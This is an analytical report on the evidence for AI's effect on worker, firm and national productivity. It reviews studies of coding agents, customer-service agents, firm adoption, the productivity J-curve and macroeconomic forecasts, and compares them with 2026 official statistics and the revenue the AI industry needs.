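Epoch AI examined the code that people contributed to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It estimated that the share of contributors' working days that produced at least 24 hours of an engineer's work rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. One person can't do that much work by hand in a day, so AI probably did much of it, but Epoch AI did not measure what the same people would have produced without AI.

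### What do agents add?

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that most of the well-known experiments tested tools that completed code or answered questions. Agents now account for much of what businesses buy, so the 2026 evidence matters most, but very little of it comes from randomised experiments.

The best large study, Microsoft's *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), followed engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. It used the output of colleagues who never adopted either agent to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without one. Through the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference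 that could be due to chance.

Microsoft's engineers already had an older form of Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% comes on top of whatever that tool was adding. But the engineers chose whether to use an agent, and some may have started using one because they were about to write a lot of code. The researchers tested their method by pretending that the roll-out had happened in October 2025. They found an effect of about −1%, close to the zero expected, but this doesn't rule out something unusual about the adopters in January. The researchers also work for a company that sells one of the two agents.

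Merging more code may cause more problems later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted into May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains. These growth rates don't show whether companies benefited overall, because bugs and incidents may have started from a low level, but they suggest that counts of pull requests leave out a growing downside.

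*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI agent in Alibaba's customer service in August 2024. Of 647 workers, 302 supervised an agent that handled standard requests by itself, while they dealt with everything else. Of all chats, 5.8% were simple enough for the agent to handle. These became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The table compares chats started by the agent with similar chats handled entirely by people.

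| How the chat ended | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished it alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a technical problem and the worker took over | 44% | +19% | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer and the worker took over | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |

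The agent saved a lot of time on the chats it finished, but it finished only about a third of those it started, and the rest took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. The 94% of chats that the agent took no part in became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose slightly, because workers could give them more attention. These chats probably contributed more to the overall 3.2% reduction in chat length than the agent's own chats did. (Chat length isn't the same as worker time, since each worker handled about three chats at once.) An agent built on a 2026 model would presumably finish more chats alone, which could make the savings much larger.

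### Why do the results differ so much?

Whether AI tools help or hurt workers' performance can depend on the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Mollick, Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues, tested 758 management consultants with GPT-4, a model from 2023. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants using it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. On a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Newer models can do much more, but an average gain still depends on which tasks the researchers chose.

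Experience seems to matter differently with agents than with earlier assistants. The assistants of 2020 to 2023 mainly helped beginners, by supplying knowledge that experts already had. At Microsoft in 2026, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more from agents than mid-level engineers did. In a survey there, one developer said agents suited senior people, who can break a job into pieces and judge the results. If that is right, agents make expertise more useful instead of partly replacing it as assistants do.

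Quality standards also affect the measured gain. METR's developers had to meet the standards of mature projects to finish a task, so their recorded time included most of the tidying up, which a count of adverts or pull requests can leave out. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral assigned more than 2,200 people to make adverts with either another person or an AI agent. Those working with agents made 50% more adverts per person, with better text, but the adverts were more alike. How much that matters depends on how much the advertiser values variety, which measures of speed and volume don't capture.

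The Microsoft study is the best guide to what agents added to software work in early 2026. An increase of about 24% in merged code is believable for people who choose to use them, though the gain in value to the company was probably smaller. Both the experiments and the Microsoft study tested older models than those on sale in December 2026, so the gains may well be larger now.

### From time saved to money

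Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week and costs the employer $100,000 a year, and that AI saves 30% of the time spent on tasks that fill 20% of the week. That frees 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of working time, or 2.4 hours a week, which cost the employer $6,000 a year. Suppose also, as in the table, that checking the AI's work takes up a quarter of the time saved, and that half of the remaining time is spent on nothing useful to the employer.

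| | Hours a week | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the tasks | 2.4 | 6,000 |
| Extra checking | −0.6 | −1,500 |
| Freed time that goes unused | −0.9 | −2,250 |
| Useful time gained | 0.9 | 2,250 |
| A subscription at $30 a month | – | −360 |
| Buyer's gain | – | 1,890 |

A 30% time saving on some tasks amounts to about 2% of the employee's total time. That time is still worth six times the price of the subscription, because the subscription costs so little compared with the employee.

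The amount to subtract for checking depends on the source of the 30% figure. METR's experiments already counted the time developers spent reviewing the AI's work, so only extra work for other people might still need to be subtracted. Estimates from chat logs leave out nearly all checking that happens outside the chat.

It is harder to tell how workers use the time they save. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe et al., 2025) reports a six-month experiment in which half of 7,137 office workers got an AI tool built into their usual software. Workers with the tool saved time, but there was no detectable change in the mix of tasks they did. They may have spent the saved time doing the same work better, or they may have gone home earlier, which benefits the worker more than the employer. An employer can gain financially from the saved time if it has a backlog of work or can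 manage with fewer staff. For example, a support centre that resolves 15% more issues per hour needs 13% fewer hours to resolve the same number of issues.

The starting figure of 6% may be too high for ordinary office work. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, in which chatbot users reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours. After the same deductions, that saving is worth about $1,050 a year, before subtracting the price of the tool.

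Agents can cost far more than $30 a month, because companies often pay for them by the token. The buyer in the example loses money if the cost exceeds about $188 a month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report that the heaviest user at Meta used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million at list prices. Few employees come near that, but a company that rewards heavy use could easily spend more than it gains.

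Employers can justify spending much more on AI tools for software developers. If a developer who costs $250,000 a year merges 24% more code with an agent, and only half of that increase is worth having after extra reviews, bugs and low-value work, the gain is 12% of $250,000, or $30,000 a year. The employer could pay $2,000 a month for the agent and still come out $6,000 a year ahead, which helps explain why businesses tolerate such high usage charges.

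These gains are large enough to support a substantial industry, but it isn't clear that they can support one as large as now planned. The lower estimates of the AI revenue needed in 2030 are around $2.4 trillion a year. Even if employers paid the entire gain to AI companies, reaching that figure would take more than a billion office workers like the one in the example, at $2,250 each, or 80 million highly paid developers, at $30,000 each. Selling today's measured time savings to employers would therefore not be enough. AI companies would also need much larger savings per worker, agents that do whole jobs, or a great deal of revenue from consumers and advertisers.

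## Do firms that adopt machine learning become more productive?

An employer benefits from the time workers save only if the whole firm produces more or spends less. Studies of firms measure effects that experiments on workers miss, such as the cost of reorganising a department around a new tool or the extra sales from a better forecast. But firm studies are harder to interpret because firms choose whether to use AI.

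### Better-run firms adopt first

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) finds that in Britain, larger, more productive and better-paying firms are more likely to use AI. If these firms were already more productive before they adopted it, a simple comparison of users with non-users would attribute to AI a productivity advantage that came from good management.

Suppose 100 well-run firms produce $120,000 per worker, 100 others produce $100,000, and AI raises output by 2% at any firm that uses it. Sixty of the well-run firms adopt it, but only ten of the others do. Adopters then average about $119,500 per worker and non-adopters about $106,200. The gap is nearly 13%, more than six times the true effect.

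Panel data, which follow the same firms over several years, can help. The adopters in the example averaged about $117,100 before they had AI, so their output rose by the true 2%. Researchers usually subtract the change at non-adopters over the same period, which is called difference-in-differences. As with staggered roll-outs, the two groups must have been on similar paths beforehand, and researchers can check this. They may also compare each adopter with a non-adopter of similar size, industry and past growth.

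Researchers can also use an instrument, something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but has no other connection with its productivity. It plays the same role as the random offers of Copilot to software developers, except that researchers don't control it. The estimate applies only to firms whose decision to adopt AI depends on the instrument, and nobody can fully test whether the instrument is connected with productivity in some other way.

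The result can even reverse depending on which differences between firms researchers account for. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2021 Census Bureau survey of American factories. Factories that used more AI seemed to produce more, but after the researchers accounted for size and industry, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. Once they also accounted for management practices and the amount of machinery, factories one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use were 1.3% less productive. Many studies lack good data on machinery, so their estimates of AI's effect may include what the machinery produces.

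### What did predictive systems do for firms?

For their 2021 paper *The Power of Prediction*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran used a survey of more than 30,000 American factories to study predictive analytics, meaning models that use past data to forecast things such as demand or machine breakdowns. Factories with predictive analytics had up to $918,000 more in sales than similar factories without it. The gains came after adoption, and an instrumental-variable analysis also suggested that adoption caused them.

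However, a factory gained only if it also had a lot of IT equipment, educated workers or a production process designed for steady flow. McElheran and colleagues say conditions are best in factories that make a small range of products in high volumes. That makes sense, because a forecasting model can learn far more from a factory that makes the same few parts all year than from one that makes every order differently.

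*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Tania Babina and three co-authors, 2024) found that American firms that hired more AI specialists grew faster but did not become clearly more productive. The researchers used CVs and job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists each firm employed between 2010 and 2018. An increase one standard deviation larger was associated with about 20% more sales over eight years, but employment rose nearly as much, so sales per worker hardly changed. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labor and capital combined, showed no clear gain either. To test whether AI hiring caused the growth, the researchers used a firm's access to graduates of universities that had been strong in AI before the boom as an instrumental variable. These firms seem to have used AI mainly to develop new products, rather than to make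 existing ones with fewer people. That can still be a good investment if the new products earn more than they cost to develop and make.

*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, by Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu, estimates that exports on eBay rose by 10.9% after the company introduced a new machine translation system in 2014. eBay switched the system on by language and country rather than letting sellers choose, so the better-run sellers couldn't adopt it first. This makes the result more convincing than most, but it measures exports rather than productivity, and some of those sales may have come at the expense of other websites or local shops.

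### The productivity J-curve

New technology often requires a firm to reorganise. Staff have to clean up data, learn the system and redesign their work around it, and they produce less while they do. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces $20 million a year. For two years, ten of the workers do nothing but redesign its processes. Output falls to $18 million a year with the same number of staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesigned processes are valuable, but the firm's accounts don't record them as an asset. In the third year all 100 workers return to production, and output rises to $23 million. A researcher who stopped after two years would find a 10% loss and miss the 15% gain over the starting level in the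 third year. If output stays at $23 million and the cost of capital is 10%, the firm recovers the lost output only in the fourth year, not counting what it paid for the technology.

In this example, the dip is partly a measurement error. McElheran and colleagues think that industrial AI also caused real disruption. They studied systems that predate the generative AI boom, such as machine vision and software that learns to schedule production. About 23% of factories used at least one of these systems in 2021. Besides the factory survey, they used a panel of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. Between 2012 and 2017, a firm whose AI use was one standard deviation higher became about 2% less productive than its own past productivity would suggest.

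Their instrument, which relies on whether a factory's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI, gives a far larger productivity loss of 44%. The researchers say this result applies only to the roughly 3% of their sample where having the expertise decided whether the factory adopted AI. These factories had digitised less of their information than average, so their AI systems had less to learn from. The estimate could also be badly distorted by even a slight direct link between the manager's answer and productivity, because factories whose managers didn't name this barrier used only about 8% more AI. A loss of 1 to 2% is more believable for a typical factory.

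Factories that used more AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which fits the idea of disruption. In factories at least 25 years old, roughly half of the productivity loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as having front-line workers review performance figures.

The evidence for the later rise is weaker. Firms that used AI by 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and labour productivity over the next four years. But this comparison includes only firms that survived until 2021, and it doesn't use an instrumental variable, so some of the firms may have grown for reasons other than AI. McElheran and colleagues can't tell when the gains overtook the earlier losses, or whether they did at the average firm.

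A dip also appears among listed companies around the world. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used a language model to search transcripts of companies' investor calls for evidence that they were using AI. They matched 1,296 companies that reported using AI in two consecutive quarters with similar companies that never did. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, revenue per employee grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at the matched companies.

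### Has generative AI changed the results?

Since ChatGPT's release, revenue per employee has grown about 1.6 percentage points a year faster at the adopters in Rice and Guerrini's data than at their matches, though the estimate is imprecise enough that the true difference could be zero. Nearly half of the gain comes from slower hiring, and revenue growth alone isn't clearly higher. Generative AI may have worked better than older systems, or companies that adopted AI before 2022 may have reached the rising part of the J-curve. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the later figures include many of the early adopters. Some companies may also have talked up AI while cutting staff for other reasons.

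European firms show larger gains. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, covers more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. It uses adoption by comparable American firms as an instrument for adoption in Europe, and estimates that AI raises labour productivity by 4%. The instrument removes the effect of good management at any one European firm, but a trend that affects a whole industry on both continents, such as a boom in demand for software, could still make the estimate too high. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses difference-in-differences and also finds higher labour productivity after adoption in Italy, though only about 10% of Italian firms used AI in 2024.

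*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings and recorded hours in Denmark, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to monthly government records up to December 2024. The effects were this small even though most employers in these occupations had encouraged or introduced chatbots and workers reported benefits.

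However, pay and hours are indirect measures of output, and neither changes if employees use the time saved to do the same work better. Danish chatbot users also reported saving little time, and employers would probably pass on only part of the gain in wages. The records are good evidence that chatbots had not transformed these jobs within two years, but they can't show whether employers gained a little.

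Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. To calculate an average effect, the researchers counted a small gain (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, and treated losses the same way. The average was a gain of 0.29% over three years, or about 2.6% at the firms that reported any effect.

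An executive can't observe what the firm would have sold without AI, and may well answer "no impact" when the true gain is 1%. The survey also counts a firm as a user if it has adopted any of several technologies, including robots and software that writes text. By that definition, 78% of American firms used AI, compared with 18% in a Census Bureau survey at about the same time. Many of these firms probably did very little with it. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

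The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, and those in the United States expected about 2.3%. They have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales a year ahead, but that is easier than predicting the effect of a new technology. Sparks, Meyer and colleagues found in another survey of American executives that measured gains lagged behind perceived gains, so these forecasts may be optimistic.

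The more recent results are more favourable than those for industrial AI before 2022, but the gains are still modest. The European estimate of 4% is hard to reconcile with executives' average of 0.29%, and the true average up to early 2026 was probably between the two. Nearly all of the data ends by January 2026, so it largely excludes the effects of this year's AI agents.

### Experiments in online retail

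In 2023 and 2024, a large retail platform that sells goods across more than 100 countries and regions ran experiments that randomly assigned generative AI to customers and products rather than to firms. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed these experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, and had detailed sales data for five of them.

| Use of generative AI | What the comparison group got | Change in sales |
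|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Ordinary search with basic translation | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if there were any | +2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages for phones | Messages written by staff | +1.6% (could be chance) |
| Rewriting titles of Google ads | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (could be chance) |

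The largest gain, 16.3%, came from using a chatbot where the retailer had previously offered customers no help. In a further test, the chatbot did about as well as human staff, so much of that gain came from answering customers at all. Shoppers who got the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, though the evidence is weaker. The ad titles may have done badly because nobody had adapted the model to advertising, and it left out words that attract buyers.

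Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive results add about $5 of sales per shopper per year. The total looks better because it leaves out the ad titles. More importantly, the gain in profit is much smaller. If the retailer kept 10% of each sale, it would gain 50 cents per shopper, before paying for the models. Shoppers didn't return more goods or leave worse ratings, so the AI doesn't seem to have led them to buy things they regretted.

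The retailer evidently found the results worth building on. By 2025 it was using generative AI in more than 60 applications, and its calls to AI models had grown twentyfold in a year. (Two of the researchers had been consultants to the company and another worked there.)

### Did 95% of pilots fail?

People often repeat the claim that hardly any company gets a return from generative AI. MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, estimated in *The GenAI Divide* (2025) that businesses had spent $30 billion to $40 billion on it and said that 95% of organisations were getting no return. The headline of *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) changed this to "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing".

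The share of organisations that put an AI tool into use is different from the share of pilots that succeed, because an organisation can run several pilots or none. MIT NANDA reports that 60% of organisations looked into specialised AI tools, 20% ran a pilot and 5% put one into use. On these figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot put a tool into use, and most of the 95% with no tool in use had never run a pilot.

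The definition of success is also unclear. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the report's finding that 5% of pilots were "extracting millions in value" while the vast majority had "no measurable P&L impact" (no visible effect on the profit and loss account). A pilot that saves $200,000 a year fits neither description. At a company with costs of $1 billion, that is 0.02% of the total, and nobody would notice it in the accounts.

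The sample is small for such a precise figure. MIT NANDA surveyed 153 business leaders, carried out 52 interviews and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. Five per cent would be about eight of the leaders, or two or three of the interviews. The survey responses came from industry conferences, so they don't represent companies in general. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the companies would have done without AI.

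The 95% figure also covers only formal AI projects. In the same study, employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, but only 40% of companies had official subscriptions (Fortune, 2025). If an employee saves two hours a week with a personal account, the company may benefit, but it has no return to record because it made no investment.

A weaker claim, that most companies in 2025 had yet to notice a financial gain from AI, is probably true. In the much larger and more representative survey by Yotzov and colleagues, most executives also saw no effect on productivity. This doesn't mean the companies' projects had failed, especially if the J-curve also applies to generative AI.

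### Which firms gain, and do they keep the profit?

Large firms seem to gain more than small ones. In the European study, the benefits went mainly to medium and large firms, and Babina and her co-authors found that growth from AI was concentrated among larger firms. A large firm can spread the cost of adapting a system over more output, and it is more likely to have the data, software and trained staff that make the system useful.

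Age has the opposite effect, at least in manufacturing. The productivity loss from industrial AI was concentrated in older factories, which had more established routines to disrupt. Firms trying to expand into new markets lost less than others, perhaps because they could use the new capacity sooner. Among British firms in the executive survey, the largest gains so far were in information and communications (0.8%) and professional and scientific services (0.5%).

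The evidence on profit is much thinner than the evidence on output:

- In American manufacturing, profits fell at firms that adopted industrial AI between 2012 and 2017.
- In Italy, adopters became more profitable, according to *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*.
- Among listed companies, adopters' operating margins before depreciation have been about 2 percentage points higher since ChatGPT's release. But this result fails Rice and Guerrini's own check, because adopters' margins were already moving differently before they adopted AI.

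Higher labour productivity can also add little to profit. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes the 4% gain in Europe to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment and software. It also finds that adopters pay higher wages. For example, if AI raises a worker's annual output from $100,000 to $104,000, but the extra equipment and software cost $2,000 a year and the worker's pay rises by $1,000, the firm keeps $1,000 of the $4,000 gain.

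Even these gains may not last. The studies compare adopters with firms that haven't adopted, so part of an adopter's gain may be business taken from rivals. Once rivals adopt the same tools, competition should lower prices and pass much of the benefit to customers. AI companies could still profit, because a firm whose rivals all use AI may have to keep paying for it just to keep the profits it already had.

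## Do the gains show in national productivity?

When one firm takes customers from another, its sales per worker rise and its rival's fall, but the country may produce no more than before. Such transfers cancel out in national productivity figures, which also include firms that gained nothing from AI or lost output while they reorganised.

### Scaling up from tasks to the economy

Most forecasts of AI's effect on national productivity rest on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. If a task makes up a share *s* of the economy and a new tool cuts its cost by a fraction *c*, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about *s* × *c*. With several tasks, the effects add up:

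TFP gain ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + …

If bookkeeping makes up 5% of the economy and new software cuts its cost by 20%, the economy can produce the same output with 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% fewer resources.

The approximation works best for small savings. If the cost of bookkeeping halves, its share of all costs falls to about 2.6%, so a second halving saves only half as much as the first. Faster bookkeeping also doesn't speed up the rest of a company's work. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing two forecasts, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings and court dates.

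The best-known low estimate first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied three figures. AI could help with tasks that make up 19.9% of GDP, it would be profitable to use AI for 23% of those, and the average cost saving would be 14.4%:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) traces these inputs to their sources. The 19.9% is from a study of which tasks language models could make much faster. The 23% is from a study that compared the cost of computer vision systems, which interpret images, with the wages they would save. For the last input, Acemoglu averaged the gains in two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, to get a labour saving of 27%. Because labour makes up only a little over half the cost of the tasks, the total saving is 14.4%.

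The table replaces one input at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Change one input | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI can help with 35% of the economy | 1.2% |
| AI can help with 60% of the economy | 2.0% |
| AI is profitable for 50% of those tasks | 1.4% |
| AI is profitable for 80% of those tasks | 2.3% |
| Labour saving of 19%, from Microsoft's coding agents | 0.47% |
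| Labour saving of 80%, from Claude's usage logs | 2.0% |

The 23% is the weakest of the original inputs, because it assumes that AI never gets cheaper. In the same computer-vision study, the profitable share rises to about 50% within ten years if costs fall by around 22% a year, and to about 80% if they halve every year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, which would cut computing costs by more than half annually. But a firm also has to pay to adapt its data and procedures.

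Newer evidence on the size of the labour saving gives less reason to raise the estimate. The 24% increase in merged code at Microsoft amounts to a saving of about 19%, which is less than Acemoglu assumed. The 80% saving from the usage logs would triple the estimate, but it covers only tasks that people chose to bring to Claude.

The inputs are multiplied together, so optimistic values compound. Using the highest figure for every input gives a gain of about 20%. A more cautious update, with 35% of the economy, half of it profitable, and the original 14.4% saving, gives 2.5%.

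Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI can help with 60% of the economy, that using it is profitable in half of that, that it saves 40% of the labour there, and that labour's share is 57%. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Other values from the same literature give between 0.07 and 1.24 points. The 0.68 figure is one scenario, although they call it their median estimate, and its 60% is near the top of their range of 18.5% to 68%. It also applies savings from jobs where AI works especially well, such as programming, to a very broad definition of what AI can help with.

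Their second estimate is based on history. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the American computer boom that began in the late 1990s. If AI is comparable, it should add a similar amount. This is useful for scale, but people disagree about whether AI is comparable.

Later estimates also exceed Acemoglu's. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief start from his method and estimate 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year, in a paper quoted by the Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (himaginary, 2025). *AI Economics* reports that Anthropic's estimate from Claude usage is 0.7 to 1.8 points, against 0.06 for Acemoglu in the same framework.

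All of these calculations treat AI as a one-time saving. Jones and Tonetti argue that most of the gain from automation comes after a machine takes over a task. Firms make the switch when the machine costs the same as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. But machines have been improving at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. At that rate, the task costs about 25% less after ten years than if a person had kept doing it, and nearly 50% less after twenty.

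The effect on annual growth also depends on the speed of adoption. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but note that economies have been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. A 5% productivity gain adds half a percentage point a year to growth if it arrives over ten years, but less than 0.2 points if it takes thirty.

### What would the gains be worth?

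The table applies each estimate to a US GDP of about $33.6 trillion. That figure follows from *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), in which the Harvard economist Jason Furman equates $840 billion with 2.5% of GDP.

| Estimate | Gain after ten years | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | $220 billion |
| Cautious update | 2.5% | $850 billion |
| OECD economists | 3–9% | $1.0–3.0 trillion |
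| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% | $2.3 trillion |
| Anthropic | 7–18% | $2.4–6.0 trillion |

The industry needs roughly $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 to break even on everything planned. Only the most optimistic estimates of the productivity gain are large enough to cover that. Acemoglu's estimated gain would cover less than a tenth of it, even if American firms paid the whole gain to AI companies. The gain in the cautious update could cover the $400 billion to $630 billion a year needed to break even on the money already spent, but only if AI companies collected between half and three-quarters of the gain well before the ten years ended.

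The AI build-out would cost more than a permanent gain of 0.66% of GDP a year is worth. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* estimates the cost at an average of 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or about 29% of one year's GDP in total. At a 10% cost of capital, the gain is worth 6.6% of one year's GDP today.

Revenue and productivity gains are different, so the comparison is rough. Acemoglu's method counts savings on things people already do but leaves out new products, which could be a large omission. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that gains seem to come mainly through innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting.

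American companies also sell AI abroad. If half of their AI revenue came from other countries, productivity gains at home would have to support only the other half. Some revenue requires no productivity gain. If a shop moves $1 million of advertising from a newspaper to a chatbot, the AI company earns $1 million, but the country may produce no more than before.

All three make the revenue target easier to reach than it appears from the table. But customers won't pay AI companies everything they save, since they would then have no reason to buy.

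### What do the official figures show?

American output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a first estimate of 3.6% annualized growth for the third quarter alone, but growth varies too much from quarter to quarter for a single figure to mean much.

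Productivity growth of 2.1% is good by recent standards. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gives an average of 1 to 1.5% since the early 2000s, and 2.7% for 2024. But 2.1% is no faster than growth before the generative AI boom. Furman calculates that productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, as 冯 (2026) reports in Yicai's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI.

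Output per hour can rise without better technology, because workers have more equipment or because firms leave less of it idle. The San Francisco Fed publishes a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that tries to remove both effects. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure grew by 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that TFP growth had turned negative in 2026. These figures do not look like a technology boom, though one year of TFP data is weak evidence because errors in the figures used to calculate TFP carry over into it.

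A modest gain from AI would not show up in these statistics. If a third of American workers had gained as much useful time as the office worker in the earlier example, about 2.25%, national output per hour would be 0.75% higher. Spread over three years, that is 0.25 percentage points a year, far smaller than the usual year-to-year variation in productivity growth. The data can therefore rule out a very large effect so far, but can't distinguish Acemoglu's estimate from zero.

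The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, used data on individual industries to estimate its effect. In their main model, AI appears to raise productivity and save inputs, but the results are less robust when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread. This is a serious weakness because any real effect should follow adoption. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two particular uses.

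Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) give the most favourable reading in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. They estimate that making and using software accounted for half of the growth in American output per hour between 2017 and 2024, and argue that AI is therefore already visible in the statistics. They expect AI to add up to 1 percentage point a year to growth in future. But very little of that software was generative AI, which hardly any firm used before 2023, and much of it wasn't machine learning at all. Software's large contribution makes a large effect from AI plausible, but the estimate doesn't measure that effect.

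In the Yicai report, Furman guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. That would be worth around $170 billion a year, and would already be three-quarters of what Acemoglu expected over a decade. Furman's figure is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and in November he described the signs of AI in productivity as "debatable and not large".

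### Building data centres and using them

AI has had a clearer effect on GDP through construction than through productivity. Building a data centre gives electricians work even if nobody ever rents its chips, so the resulting growth doesn't show whether AI makes firms more productive.

Even this effect is smaller than the spending suggests, because the United States buys most of the equipment from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces:

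GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on foreign chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million. Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP because the investment figure includes goods made abroad, so GDP rises by only $25 million.

Furman ran the build-out through the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed imports made up 75% of the extra spending (closer to 90% for computers and about 10% for construction). In the simulation, GDP was about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the build-out. Including the boom in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend more, raised the effect to about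 0.6%.

Both figures measure the level of GDP after more than two years of building, so the effect on any one year's growth is smaller still. In the model, the extra demand also raises interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The simulation excludes any productivity gains from using AI.

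Furman calculated that without investment in data centres and information technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (reported in Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). The calculation removed the investment but not the imports that came with it, so it overstated how much the economy depended on AI. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that data centres and chip factories added 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth over about three years, and warn that this figure is also too high because of imports.

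AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve estimates in Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks*. Imported equipment greatly reduced that contribution, with net imports of computers and their parts alone taking 0.45 points off growth.

Once the chips are running, selling access to them counts as output, but GDP rises only if somebody ends up with more. Suppose a law firm pays an AI company $1 million a year and serves its clients exactly as before, with the same staff and the same fees. The AI company's sales rise by $1 million and the law firm's contribution to GDP falls by $1 million. Total GDP hasn't changed. AI revenue from businesses can therefore grow quickly for a while without any rise in national productivity, although firms that gain nothing should eventually stop paying. (Subscriptions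 that consumers or foreign customers buy do add to GDP directly.)

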